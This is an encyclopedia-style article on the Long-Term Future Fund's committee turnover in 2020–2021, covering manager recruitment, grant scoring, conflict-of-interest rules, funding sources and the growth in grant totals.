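# The Long-Term Future Fund's change of committee, 2020–2021

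## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and who ran it in 2020?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that used donations to make grants, mostly small, to people trying to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. It was part of EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism launched in February 2017. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, and the Centre is one of its main charities. EA Funds had separate funds for several causes, including animal welfare and global health, and donors picked a cause and let that fund's grantmakers choose the projects. The LTFF's grantmakers, called "fund managers", were volunteers with other jobs, and they gave more to work on the safety of artificial intelligence than to anything else.

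Between mid-2020 and mid-2021, the committee changed almost completely. Adam Gleave, Asya Bergal and Evan Hubinger joined, Helen Toner and Matt Wage left, and Bergal replaced Wage as chair. Only Oliver Habryka served throughout. The fund's managers announced its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026).

### Why a fund for small grants

The fund's name refers to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. Its supporters reason that far more people could live in the centuries ahead than live now, so the loss from an event that ended civilisation would go far beyond the deaths it caused at the time. Even slightly reducing the chance of such an event could therefore do a great deal of good. A common objection is that nobody can foresee what an action will do centuries from now, so actions would still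 have to be judged by their short-run effects.

The managers funded some research on that objection. In *November 2020* (2020), one of the Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports (public accounts of its grants), Habryka explained a grant of up to $55,000 to David Bernard, a doctoral student at the Paris School of Economics. Bernard planned to collect forecasts of the effects of social interventions and compare them with the results of randomised trials over one to twenty years. He conceded that these periods are still much shorter than those longtermists care about.

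Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave far more money to the same causes. But it very rarely made grants below about $300,000, Habryka said in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Ask Us Anything!*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2020. Private donors could not easily make these smaller grants themselves, because gifts to individuals, or to projects without charity status, often earn no tax relief. The Centre was legally set up to make tax-deductible grants to individuals, and the managers knew enough people in the field to get references quickly for someone with no track record.

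Some of the resulting grants were very small by foundation standards. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists $7,700 for Sofia Jativa Vega to develop a project on inferring people's mental models from their behaviour. In November the managers gave $3,579 to Maximilian Negele to study how long universities, foundations and Catholic orders survive, and up to $40,000 to an anonymous doctoral student in AI safety whose university salary did not cover a new laptop.

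Gleave added that interest in AI safety had grown much faster than organisations could hire. He estimated that most could grow by only 10 to 30 per cent a year and still mentor new staff properly. Grants to individuals gave capable people somewhere to develop in the meantime. Larger grants also suited the fund badly. Habryka estimated that supporting three organisations at $500,000 a year each would use almost the whole budget, and he doubted that the managers had the capacity to hold an organisation of that size to account.

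### From one manager to a committee

The fund began with a single manager, Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy who also ran the EA Funds pot for community building. By July 2018 the LTFF had publicly recorded only one grant, of about $14,000, and had a balance of more than $1 million. People on the forum were complaining about the delay and the lack of communication. Beckstead answered that he could make most of the grants he favoured through Open Philanthropy, which had more money to give, and that he had no time to vet unsolicited proposals from one or two people. He then recommended grants that used up the balance. The fund later specialised in the kind of proposals he had been turning away.

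That autumn the Centre for Effective Altruism replaced him with a team and kept him on as an adviser. The chair was Matt Fallshaw, a technology entrepreneur who spent nearly half his time on projects for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. The other members were Toner, Habryka, Wage and Alex Zhu. The Centre expected a team to put more effort into each grant, publish fuller explanations and draw on a wider network. It also scheduled three grant rounds a year and called the arrangement a pilot. One commenter asked what qualified the new members to judge research proposals, since none seemed to have a record as a researcher. Fallshaw replied that he had picked them for their intelligence, knowledge and connections, among other things, and that they would consult specialists when they didn't know enough themselves.

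The Long-Term Future Fund's managers reported in *November 2018* (2018) that they had granted $95,500 to four recipients after a very short application process, and admitted that they had run out of time to evaluate many promising applications. The next round drew heavy criticism on the forum. Jonas Vollmer, an adviser to the fund who became head of EA Funds in 2020, later said that some of the April 2019 grants had not been good and some of the critics had been right.

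Wage became chair in mid-2019, when Fallshaw stepped down, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). Zhu left in early 2020, leaving three managers, Wage, Toner and Habryka. Habryka called this a great loss, because he thought the fund was under pressure to make safer grants and Zhu had countered that pressure.

### Gleave and Bergal join

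Wage looked for people with AI expertise. The managers wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) that they wanted colleagues with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research, especially after Zhu left, and that they expected more good applications in those areas. Wage made the appointments after consulting the other managers and the advisers. Each candidate first worked on one grant round as a trial, Gleave in March 2020 and Bergal in July.

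Gleave was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where he worked on technical AI safety under Stuart Russell. He had published several machine learning papers, and before that had worked as a quantitative trader to earn money to donate. Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, a small non-profit that studies how and when advanced AI might arrive, and summarized papers for the AI Alignment Newsletter. She had also done research at Open Philanthropy on subjects ranging from animal welfare to biosecurity.

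The fund announced both appointments in September. Bergal dates her start to June 2020 in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), so she evidently counts the trial as part of her service. Wage and Toner both stayed on, Wage as chair.

Because the fund hired from a small field, committee members sat out some of its decisions, as the same report shows. That round's two largest grants, $75,000 each, went to CHAI and AI Impacts. Gleave took no part in the discussion or vote on the CHAI grant, and Bergal took no part in either for the AI Impacts grant.

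### How the managers decided on a grant

In November 2020 the managers published a document on how they chose grants, and from 4 to 7 December they answered questions about it. Together, the document and the answers cover most of the procedure.

A first reading removed about 40 per cent of applications because they were out of scope or plainly too weak. Habryka gave the example of a request to fund a local charity that helps people recycle. The chair then assigned each remaining application to one manager, which Bergal recalls was the only difference between the chair and the other managers at the time. That manager read the application closely, often interviewed the applicant, and sometimes read the applicant's earlier work, called referees or asked outside experts. The manager then wrote a short assessment and proposed a score.

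The other managers then voted, except those with a conflict of interest. Scores ran from −5 to +5, with 0 for no impact and negative numbers for harm. The managers averaged the scores and funded applications that reached 2.5. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the Long-Term Future Fund's later account of the same system, gives the threshold's historical range as 2.0 to 2.5. Between 15 and 30 per cent of the applications that passed the first reading received a grant.

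When scores are averaged, one enthusiastic manager can get a proposal funded despite colleagues' doubts, and one alarmed manager can block a proposal the others like. If four of five managers give a proposal 2, which is below the bar, and the fifth gives it 5, the average is 2.6 and the applicant gets the money. If four give it 4 and the fifth, who expects real damage, gives it −5, the average is 2.2 and the proposal fails. Bergal said the fund paid for plenty of projects that at least one manager had scored below the bar. In the April 2019 round (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), the managers had instead combined independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus, which gives a lone enthusiast less influence.

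The managers only recommended grants. The Centre ran legal and financial checks before it paid, and every recipient had to send progress reports. The managers reviewed past work in detail when someone applied for a renewal. Otherwise they reviewed grants informally, mostly those that had been controversial or had turned out unusually well or badly. They made no formal forecasts of what a grant would achieve. Habryka had tried forecasting for his own work at LessWrong, a discussion site, and found that a useful set of forecasts took five to ten hours to write.

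### A disagreement about independent researchers

The managers disagreed about whether people do good research on their own, a question that came up in every round. Gleave thought they mostly don't, arguing that organisations offer structure and mentorship. Before backing a long period of independent work, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Habryka thought much longtermist research was well suited to individuals or very small teams, and compared funding them to the way academic funders back single scholars. He also thought that online forums now let such people contribute without belonging to an institution.

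This reflected different views of institutions. Habryka wrote in the September 2020 report that he had several times met authors who had to cut their papers' most important contributions to AI safety to get through peer review. He was sceptical of research that stayed too close to mainstream machine learning, but noted that most of his colleagues were not. In the December session, a commenter argued that there were too few entry-level safety jobs for all the capable people. Bergal agreed and gave this as a reason to fund independent work. Gleave largely agreed that jobs were scarce, but preferred to help organisations grow faster.

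The disagreement blocked fewer grants than one might expect. Gleave wrote the case for giving $25,000 to Joe Collman, an independent researcher, because Collman had already made progress alone and had begun working with a researcher at OpenAI. Habryka wrote the case for CHAI, an academic centre whose future impact he openly doubted. In November he was most excited about $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's independent work on a mathematical theory of AI alignment, though he had not fully understood her research agenda and relied on references from other researchers. These applications all succeeded, but the fund did not publish its rejections, so the record does not show the cases where one manager's doubts led to a rejection.

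### What donors thought

In a survey earlier in 2020, EA Funds asked donors how likely they were, on a scale from 1 to 10, to recommend the LTFF to a friend or colleague. The average answer was 6.5, but some satisfied donors gave low scores only because their friends had no interest in longtermism, so the figure is hard to interpret. The comments showed that some donors had not realised how many of the grants concerned AI. Others wanted more "legible" grants, meaning ones an outsider can easily judge, such as gifts to established institutions. Some asked how the managers handled conflicts of interest.

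EA Funds stopped suggesting a default split of donations across its funds, so donors had to choose the LTFF deliberately. It added a climate change fund for donors who had expected one, began work on stricter rules for grants to managers' acquaintances, and considered a separate fund for safer, more legible longtermist grants. The managers did not move away from AI. The report that described the donors' surprise also announced two new managers with AI backgrounds.

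In December, a commenter objected that, by their count, AI had received more than half of all the money the fund had ever granted, and about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had received $114,000 across five grants. The first sentence of the fund's web page named the two risks side by side, and the commenter asked why nearly all the managers came from AI if they meant to treat the risks equally. Vollmer replied that few people applied with pandemic projects, and that playing the subject down on the page would bring in even fewer. Gleave said he valued extra work in the two areas about equally. The shortage of applications explains part of the imbalance, but the fund had also turned down a large share of the biosecurity applications it received.

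The wish for legible grants, ones that outsiders can follow, conflicted with what Habryka wanted. He told the session that pressure towards lower-risk grants had reduced the fund's expected value "by a lot" and was one reason he had become less engaged, though he was fairly optimistic that this would change. Gleave was more willing to give up some expected value for legible grants, which he argued make the managers accountable and bring in donors who do not know them personally.

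In December 2020 the committee had five members: Wage (chair), Toner, Habryka, Gleave and Bergal. Vollmer thought the fund was now limited mainly by the managers' capacity to evaluate and seek out grants, and he was already setting up an application process for new managers.

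## How were the 2021 managers chosen, and what did critics say?

Until December 2020, EA Funds filled committee places case by case, and managers did not serve fixed terms. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, it and the fund chairs agreed on new managers in 2019 after consulting other managers and outside advisers. Wage had picked Gleave and Bergal in much the same way, with an added trial round.

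In *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere (2021) explained why they wanted something more formal. The November 2020 round had brought a record number of applications, and managers were running out of time to read them at the LTFF, the Animal Welfare Fund, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement itself. Several managers had also decided they would probably leave soon. Fixed terms would give EA Funds a regular occasion to review each manager's work, and clearer expectations might make managers more comfortable disagreeing with EA Funds or the Centre. Vollmer and Deere also hoped to let good grantmakers direct money if they could not already do so elsewhere, for instance in a job at a large foundation.

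### Tests, references and a committee of four

EA Funds asked current managers, trustees and advisers to suggest candidates instead of advertising the posts. It sent the suggested candidates the job description and let them suggest others. This produced 66 applications from new candidates for the three funds together, and some of the existing managers reapplied.

Each candidate did work tests or submitted similar earlier work, such as a test from an application to Open Philanthropy. In the tests, candidates evaluated a grant and described projects the fund could help create. Anyone who wanted to be chair also wrote a strategy for the fund. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded each piece without knowing who had written it. EA Funds then held interviews and checked formal and informal references.

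These sources of evidence sometimes conflicted. EA Funds had reason not to rely too heavily on the tests, since a strong candidate could have a bad day or be new to that kind of exercise. But relying on informal references risked creating an echo chamber, because they come from people who already know and like each other's judgement. Vollmer and Deere chose a compromise between the two and admitted they weren't sure it was right. When candidates did very well on one test and below average on the other, EA Funds gave slightly more weight to judging grants than to inventing projects. The most experienced people also tended to have the least time to offer.

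Vollmer, Beckstead, Claire Zabel and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the appointments. Vollmer was executive director of EA Funds, and the other three were trustees of the Centre. They stood aside from some discussions and decisions because of conflicts of interest, though the announcement gives no details. The new terms ran for two years, and the March–April 2021 grant round served as a probation period.

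### Who left and who joined

On 23 March 2021, EA Funds announced that Bergal would chair the LTFF, with Gleave and Habryka as the other regular managers. Bergal later said she had been appointed in February. Toner and Wage had left the committee, and Wage became an adviser alongside Beckstead and Nicole Ross.

EA Funds published little about why managers left. Vollmer and Deere wrote only that some managers, whom they did not name, had planned to leave to focus on other projects. They did not say whether Toner or Wage had reapplied. Two years later, Bergal wrote that managers who left during her time had generally wanted to prioritize their other work, and she listed Wage and Toner first among the departures.

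The search was meant to add capacity, but it left the LTFF with three regular managers instead of five. All three had served before. EA Funds planned to appoint several more over the following months. In the meantime, it tried out "guest managers", who would serve for one or more rounds. The first were Daniel Eth, a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Ozzie Gooen, who had built forecasting software; and Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at MIRI.

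Vollmer and Deere expected guests to bring in different views and to learn grantmaking by doing it. EA Funds could also see how the guests worked before offering anyone a longer post. But the chair had to train them, and regular managers had to check their recommendations more closely. The managers had been volunteers, but Bergal told a commenter that they could now choose to work as contractors at $40 an hour.

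Hubinger wrote up five grants in his guest round, from $2,491 for a paper on the evolution of altruism to $48,000 for research engineers at CHAI. On 17 June 2021 EA Funds listed him as a newly appointed regular manager. The next guest was Luisa Rodriguez, who had researched the risks of nuclear war. She served in June and July (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). The four regular managers were still in place at the end of the year, when they wrote up the next set of grants (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *December 2021*).

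| Date | Regular managers | Guest managers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020, after Zhu left | Wage (chair), Toner, Habryka | None |
| September–December 2020 | Wage (chair), Toner, Habryka, Gleave, Bergal | None |
| March–April 2021 | Bergal (chair), Habryka, Gleave | Eth, Gooen, Hubinger |
| June–July 2021 | Bergal (chair), Habryka, Gleave, Hubinger | Rodriguez |
| December 2021 | Bergal (chair), Habryka, Gleave, Hubinger | None listed |

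### Private recruitment

Commenting on the announcement, forum user Brian Tan wrote that private recruitment had been sensible for the regular manager positions. But he asked EA Funds to let anyone apply to be a guest manager, or at least to post a short expression-of-interest form. He said he was somewhat interested himself but did not know who in the network would nominate him.

Vollmer replied that if 200 people each spent an hour on a form, EA Funds might appoint five of them, who might each work about 50 hours for the fund. The community would then be spending 200 hours to improve how it used 250. He also repeated the reasons for keeping the main search private, which were that managers control large sums and see sensitive information, so EA Funds wanted people whose record it could check through acquaintances, and that well-connected managers do better work. The test results seemed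 to support him, because candidates recommended by EA Funds' own contacts scored substantially better on anonymous tests than those recommended by other candidates or community members.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because almost everyone who took the tests had been recommended by somebody. It suggests that a recommendation from someone close is a good sign, but it can't show how complete outsiders would have scored. Tan also responded to the arithmetic by proposing a ten-minute form, after which EA Funds would invite the best 10 to 30 people to spend an hour on a longer one. With 200 applicants, they would spend at most about 63 hours in total. Vollmer replied that EA Funds would first need a faster and more reliable way to screen the forms, and that the existing process would find people as well connected as Tan.

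Michael Aird, a researcher on long-term risks, had an intuition that effective altruist organisations recruited privately slightly too often, which he had formed after several of them approached him that way. He still found Vollmer's reasons fairly convincing. Vollmer's calculation left out one benefit of an open call, since guest manager positions were also trials for permanent ones. Hubinger went from guest to permanent manager within three months, so people left off the list of possible guests also missed that route to a permanent position.

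### A committee weighted towards AI

The donor's complaint in December that nearly all the managers came from AI still largely applied in March. Vollmer and Deere acknowledged that the new team's expertise lay mostly in AI and in "macrostrategy", the study of which large-scale developments matter most for the long-run future. The managers would continue to ask outside experts about other subjects. EA Funds might appoint specialists in those subjects later, but it leaned towards generalists because each subject brought in few applications.

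Aird welcomed the admission. He had been uneasy that the fund presented itself as broad while its managers and grants focused mostly on AI. He thought AI deserved more attention than any other single longtermist topic, but not more than half of the total. Ideally, he wrote, at least one manager would spend half or more of their effort on other longtermist priorities, such as pandemics, nuclear war or forecasting. He thought Gooen met that standard and Eth might, but none of the regular managers did. Vollmer said he personally agreed and would raise the point in the internal discussion.

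In the guest round, Eth, who had no background in biosecurity, handled a $37,500 grant to a company that analyses genetic material from environmental samples, which could help to detect new pathogens early. He asked a specialist whether this kind of sequencing was valuable and relied partly on the answer. Asking a specialist is a reasonable way to check an idea once somebody has applied with it, but it does less to attract applications like this one, which were scarce. When EA Funds made one of the three guests permanent in June, it chose the one who worked on AI safety.

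### Unnamed guests and a chair with two jobs

At first, the announcement didn't name the guest managers. Peter Hurford, another commenter, asked why their names were secret. Habryka answered that he didn't know either, and offered to post them in 24 hours if nobody objected. Vollmer supplied them less than an hour and a half later. He said that EA Funds had never meant to hide the names and would have published them in the payout reports in May. He added that the list had changed several times during the round, which made it a nuisance to keep up to date. Under that plan, applicants would not have known during the round who might be judging them.

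No one in the thread commented on a larger matter, which was that Bergal had recently accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. Vollmer and Deere disclosed this in one line and said that they had considered the implications and expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides. They did not say what the benefits or downsides were. The appointment fitted poorly with their stated wish for grantmakers with no link to a large foundation's money. Two of the four people who made the appointments, Beckstead and Zabel, also worked at Open Philanthropy.

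One risk was that applicants would take one funder's decision as a hint about the other's. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report *May 2021* (2021), Bergal wrote that her views were her own and that neither a grant nor a refusal from the LTFF indicated what Open Philanthropy would do. She repeated this in the July report.

Such a notice cannot prevent two funders from coming to think alike. Gooen raised this danger in the May report when he explained a $60,000 grant to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university programme that Open Philanthropy already supported but wanted others to fund too. He pointed out that the LTFF could easily defer to Open Philanthropy about which groups deserved money, which would defeat the main purpose of having several funders. The voting system gave some protection, since Bergal had one of six votes in that round. EA Funds later announced steps to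 distance itself from Open Philanthropy, in an update linked from the *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023).

### When the expert knows the applicant

The managers were working researchers in a small field and often knew the applicants. In the Long-Term Future Fund's December session, Vollmer recalled one earlier case in which the managers might not have dealt well with a conflict of interest. He also knew of 2019 grants where donors had suspected a conflict, but either none existed or the managers had handled it properly.

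Habryka had been trying to write rules on conflicts of interest since before the new managers arrived. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) proposed that managers should have to stand aside in only a few cases, chiefly when the applicant was a close relative or someone they had been in a relationship with in the past year. Disclosure would be enough for housemates, close friends and collaborators. Habryka suggested rough thresholds of about four hours a month together for a close friend, and 50 hours of work or $10,000 at stake for a significant collaboration. The Centre's own draft rules, which Habryka meant to supplement, already kept managers from deciding on grants to an organisation where they worked or had worked in the previous year.

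He reasoned that usually only one or two managers knew enough to judge an application, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. The whole committee could not spend more than about an hour on any one grant. If the best-informed manager stood aside, the others would have to rely on that manager's judgment anyway or leave a good project unfunded. He preferred to keep the manager's vote, disclose the connection and collect more references.

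Several readers found this too lax. Will Bradshaw thought that a close friendship or an active collaboration should obviously require a manager to stand aside. Gooen, who became a guest manager a year later, asked why one manager could not deal with the applicant while others made the decision. Vollmer saw little downside to standing aside, since managers could still share what they knew with colleagues. Habryka answered that, in his experience, managers who stood aside also stopped arguing for the grant, which then tended to be rejected.

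The published grants only partly test this prediction. The September 2020 grants to CHAI and AI Impacts were approved even though Gleave and Bergal recused themselves. In May 2021, five of the 27 grants carried a note that at least one manager had done so, totalling about $263,000, or 16 per cent of the money. So a project could get funding without the manager best placed to support it. But the payout reports would not show a proposal that failed because no other manager understood it.

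Some connections also remained when managers stood aside. Gleave wrote the case for the grant to AI Impacts, where his new colleague worked as a contractor. In May the managers gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research in collaboration with Hubinger. Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion, but Gleave, usually wary of independent research, counted Hubinger's informal mentoring of about an hour a week among his reasons for making an exception. Hubinger wrote the case for the $48,000 grant to CHAI. Gleave stayed out of the vote and the final discussion, but the managers had asked him early on about the two engineers the grant would support, and he had praised their work. This arrangement was close to what Vollmer had recommended, and it meant that a good part of the evidence came from the person with the conflict.

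In two of the other cases, both Eth and Gooen stood aside, leaving four managers to vote. One was an $80,000 grant to David Manheim for a study of how different risks from AI relate to each other, which Eth was helping to lead. The other was $70,000 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose new longtermist team included Aird, the critic of the committee's make-up. For an anonymous $33,000 grant, which readers could not check for connections themselves, the managers stated that there were no conflicts and asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI for an outside opinion.

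Donors still could not read the rules behind these decisions. A commenter asked for them in March 2021, and Vollmer hoped to publish them within weeks. After the commenter asked again in January 2022, Vollmer posted the internal draft on the 13th, explaining that EA Funds was short of staff and had not finished a polished version.

The draft adopted the critics' position on the main dispute of 2020. Managers who were close friends with an applicant, worked closely with them or lived with them were to stay out of the discussion and the vote by default, and to give up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write freely. They could still answer questions, as an outside referee would. Managers were to report conflicts to the chair, who was to report her own to the executive director. Penalties for breaking the rules ranged from a warning to removal from the committee and the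 return of the grant money.

The 2022 draft addressed Habryka's worry with an exception. If only the conflicted manager understood a proposal and no other good funder could take it on, the draft allowed that manager to evaluate it rather than leave it unevaluated, provided that the chair and the executive director discussed the case carefully first. But the draft dropped the public disclosure that Habryka had proposed in 2020 to make up for lenient voting rules. Managers no longer had to mention conflicts or recusals in the payout reports.

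## How did the fund's grantmaking change in 2021?

The committee that took over in early 2021 had fewer regular managers than the old one, but it gave away far more money. The fund published these totals in its payout reports:

| Payout report | Total | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | $488,350 | 13 | $37,600 |
| September 2020 | $394,200 | 12 | $32,900 |
| November 2020 | up to $505,000 | 11 | $45,900 |
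| All of 2020 | about $1.39 million | 36 | $38,500 |
| May 2021 | $1,650,795 | 27 | $61,100 |
| July 2021 | $982,469 | 18 | $54,600 |
| August–December 2021 | $2,081,577 | 34 | $61,200 |
| All of 2021 | about $4.71 million | 79 | $59,700 |

The managers gave 3.4 times as much in 2021 as in 2020. They made 2.2 times as many grants, and the average grant was 1.5 times as large. But the median grant, among those with published amounts, was about $33,000 in both years. The average rose because the managers made 12 grants of $100,000 or more in 2021, compared with four in 2020, and those 12 accounted for about half of the money.

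Several of these totals are uncertain. The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 report gives a total of 13 grants and $488,350 at the top, but lists 12 grants that add up to $552,900. Bergal counted 34 grants for 2020. In May 2021 the managers expected to get up to $220,000 back from other funders. The July total includes $10,000 that the recipient never took, and in the last months of the year the managers passed $110,000 of the listed grants to private funders. Even if every correction is made in the direction that reduces the growth, the fund gave three times as much in 2021 as in 2020.

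### Rolling applications and optional reports

In June 2021, EA Funds ended the LTFF's grant rounds and let people apply at any time. The managers aimed to decide on most applications within 21 days, on all of them within 42, and on urgent ones within a few days. Vollmer said that payment typically came about three and a half weeks after a decision, because EA Funds paid in monthly batches. One commenter welcomed the change and said they knew of people who had moved on to work they thought less valuable because no round was open. The voting system suited rolling applications because the managers already compared each application's average score with a fixed threshold.

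EA Funds also invited the public to suggest people or projects to fund, though it expected to follow up on only a few suggestions. It would consider grants from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more.

The June announcement had already offered anonymous grants without public reporting. In November, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (Bergal and Vollmer, 2021) allowed every applicant to decline a public report. A year earlier, the managers had heard that their detailed reports might discourage people from applying. Declining would have very little effect on the chances of individuals and new organisations, but might slightly reduce those of established organisations.

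Two recipients in the August–December period declined. The other 32 grants add up to about $1.78 million, so those two apparently received around $300,000, or 15 per cent of the total. Some donors wrote on the forum that the new rule made them less likely to give through EA Funds. One suggestion was to publish totals by type of grant without naming the recipients.

The fund also told donors less about the grants it did publish. Bergal and colleagues explained in one report that they had written shorter reports because they had more grants and limited time, and that they planned to write a single sentence about most future grants. Several grants in that report have no explanation beyond the project's description.

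### New money from large donors

In *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, Bergal (2021) told donors in March that the current grant round would use up most of the fund's balance. She had expected the fund to spend about $2 million that year, but now thought $4 million to $8 million was plausible without lowering its bar for grants. When a commenter asked why Open Philanthropy didn't give the fund $1 million a year, she replied that the fund would probably approach large institutions if the funding gap persisted. It had just applied for about $1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a programme through which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors support work on long-term risks.

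That application brought in less than the managers had hoped. In their report on the grants made up to July, which came out months late, Bergal and colleagues wrote that Tallinn had given $675,000 through the programme. At the end of the year, the Long-Term Future Fund received two larger gifts, which it listed as $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy. The three gifts total $4.68 million, almost as much as the fund granted in 2021, although most of the money came too late to pay for that year's grants. Bergal expected that small donors could no longer sustain the fund and it would rely mainly on large ones.

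Both of the year-end donors had ties to the committee. Habryka was one of six "recommenders" in the round that produced the $1,417,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Each recommender estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant organisation, and the donors decided how far to trust each recommender. The programme was designed to favour projects that at least one recommender was excited about. The announcement does not say whether Habryka assessed the fund he helped to run.

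Open Philanthropy employed Bergal and supplied more than half of the institutional money. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022) records a related commitment, dated February 2022, of $7,783,000 over two years for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund together. The $2,583,000 may be part of that sum. The managers still chose the grants, but the fund was supposed to be a source of money independent of Open Philanthropy, and it now relied partly on Open Philanthropy's funding.

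### How the new managers argued for grants

Gleave wrote the case for one of the largest grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's May report, $200,000 for David Krueger's new AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge. The money was for doctoral students and computing power, and the fund expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to repay up to $120,000 of it. Gleave thought CHAI was the only academic lab with a critical mass of people working on technical safety, so many students interested in it ended up in labs that studied something else. He estimated that training in a safety lab would save a student six months to a year of catching up after graduation. He also thought the lab might draw in researchers with no link to effective altruism, which could be its largest benefit but was also one of the least certain.

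He looked through a list of prospective students, and a current student confirmed that computing power was scarce. He worried most that Krueger could spend the money on a student the fund would have rejected. He accepted that risk because Krueger had a strong incentive to choose well and needed to make offers quickly. He also expected the lab to matter less if experienced supervisors became plentiful, but judged that its short-term benefits alone "barely" justified the grant.

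In the same report, Gleave estimated the cost of each extra hour of research from one grant. The fund was giving $41,869 to an anonymous Oxford doctoral student, whose stipend was about $21,000 a year, to spend over two years on things like home office equipment, a cleaner and meal replacements. Gleave guessed that $20,000 a year would free two to eight more hours a week for research. Over a 50-week year, that is 100 to 400 hours, at $50 to $200 an hour.

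He would gladly pay a typical junior AI safety researcher $50 an hour, would still weakly favour paying $100, and leaned against paying $200. A particular person's record could change these figures by a factor of four in either direction. He also preferred ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work to eleven who each produce one. The total is the same, but a smaller field spends less time keeping its members informed, and a field's reputation depends partly on the average quality of its researchers.

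The calculation depends heavily on the guess about extra hours, which Gleave did not support with data. It also leaves out whether the research is useful. He considered that separately and estimated about a 25 per cent chance that this student would not move to directly relevant work within three years.

Hubinger put more weight on people than on projects. He wanted researchers with a strong record to have "a sort of tenure", with the fund supporting them even when he doubted their current idea. In May he applied this to Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford. He recommended $3,273 for David Reber to test one of Cohen's theories in practice, though he suspected that the theory's guarantees would fail for modern AI systems. When Reber stopped working with Cohen, the managers gave $28,320 to James Bernardi to take over the project, and Hubinger left the choice of collaborator to Cohen.

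Hubinger was more enthusiastic about a $150,000 grant to Nick Hay, who planned to build simulated groups of agents that an AI system would have to learn to fit into. Fitting in is an ill-defined task, so a system would probably need to learn from feedback in complicated ways. Hubinger expected that difficulty to expose real problems in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

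At the end of the year he recommended the largest grant of 2021 with a published amount, $305,000 for PIBBSS, a new summer fellowship that paired people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. The managers were impressed by the mentors who had signed up. They worried that the fellows would leave the field after the summer, but thought the grant was worth making, partly to find out how many would stay.

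Bergal wrote the case for funding a tournament to forecast existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. One of its organisers was Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how people can forecast more accurately. The managers first approved $572,000, more than the total in any 2020 payout report, but another donor covered $372,000 of it.

Experts would choose 10 questions about the distant future and 20 about earlier warning signs, and two groups of skilled forecasters would answer them. The organisers could check the answers about warning signs within one to three years. For the long-run questions, they would reward forecasters for coming close to the other group's median, on the theory that forecasters can best predict another careful group's answer by giving a sincere estimate. This gives forecasters a reason to take the questions seriously, but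 the two groups could still agree because they share a mistake.

Bergal was mainly interested in credibility. She guessed that the best existing estimates were in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but thought outsiders would take figures from Tetlock's team more seriously. Because the organisers knew less about existential risk than about forecasting, she asked Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, to check in with them regularly.

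### Did standards fall?

The managers were frank when the case for a grant was weak. Hubinger called a $100,000 grant to Aryeh Englander "quite marginal". Englander worked on AI at a laboratory with close ties to the US government, and the grant let him go half-time to study for a doctorate. Hubinger also admitted that he had no strong argument for Dan Hendrycks's $10,000 competition to measure happiness, which Hendrycks ended up not running. But the old committee had also willingly backed projects that would probably fail, and then set a higher bar for renewing them, as Gleave said at the fund's question session in December 2020.

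In March 2021, Bergal compared the fund's current round with that of April 2019. The fund had received 129 applications, desk-rejected 33 and expected to fund 20 to 30 of the rest. By her count, it had funded 13 of 91 applications in April 2019, or 14 per cent. Since then, the average request had risen from about $50,000 to $80,000, and the median from about $25,000 to $50,000. The managers eventually made 25 grants from the March 2021 round, or 19 per cent of applications. The fund's April 2019 report lists more than 20 grants, so the earlier rate was probably well above 14 per cent, and the fund may not have become less selective.

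When a commenter asked why standards might have fallen, Bergal pointed to the new members and a change in procedure. The managers had moved their discussions from one shared spreadsheet to a separate document for each grant, and one of them felt less able to keep track of the round as a result. Bergal still believed the old team would have made similar decisions, because she had followed every grant closely, knew how her former colleagues thought and had asked some of them for advice. She attributed the growth in spending mostly to the number of applications, and did not think the average application was much better than before.

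Her argument relies on her judgement of a committee she had just taken over, but the overlap in membership supports it. Bergal, Gleave and Habryka had voted in the November 2020 round, so half of the six people voting in March came from the old committee.

Another commenter thought the bar might be too high. The commenter argued that when the fund turns down someone who asks for a certain hourly wage, it implies that the work is worth less than that wage, and that the applicant would then do more good by earning the money elsewhere and donating it. Bergal answered that she was rejecting a proposal, and that the same person might come back with a better one. Many of those people needed guidance, but the field had too few mentors to provide it.

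The commenter then proposed funding anyone above a certain level of talent, arguing that busy grantmakers who judge projects in advance tend to favour ideas like their own. Bergal gave talent a lot of weight but would not rely on it alone. AI safety was still a new field, and she feared that amateurish work would put off the capable people the field needed.

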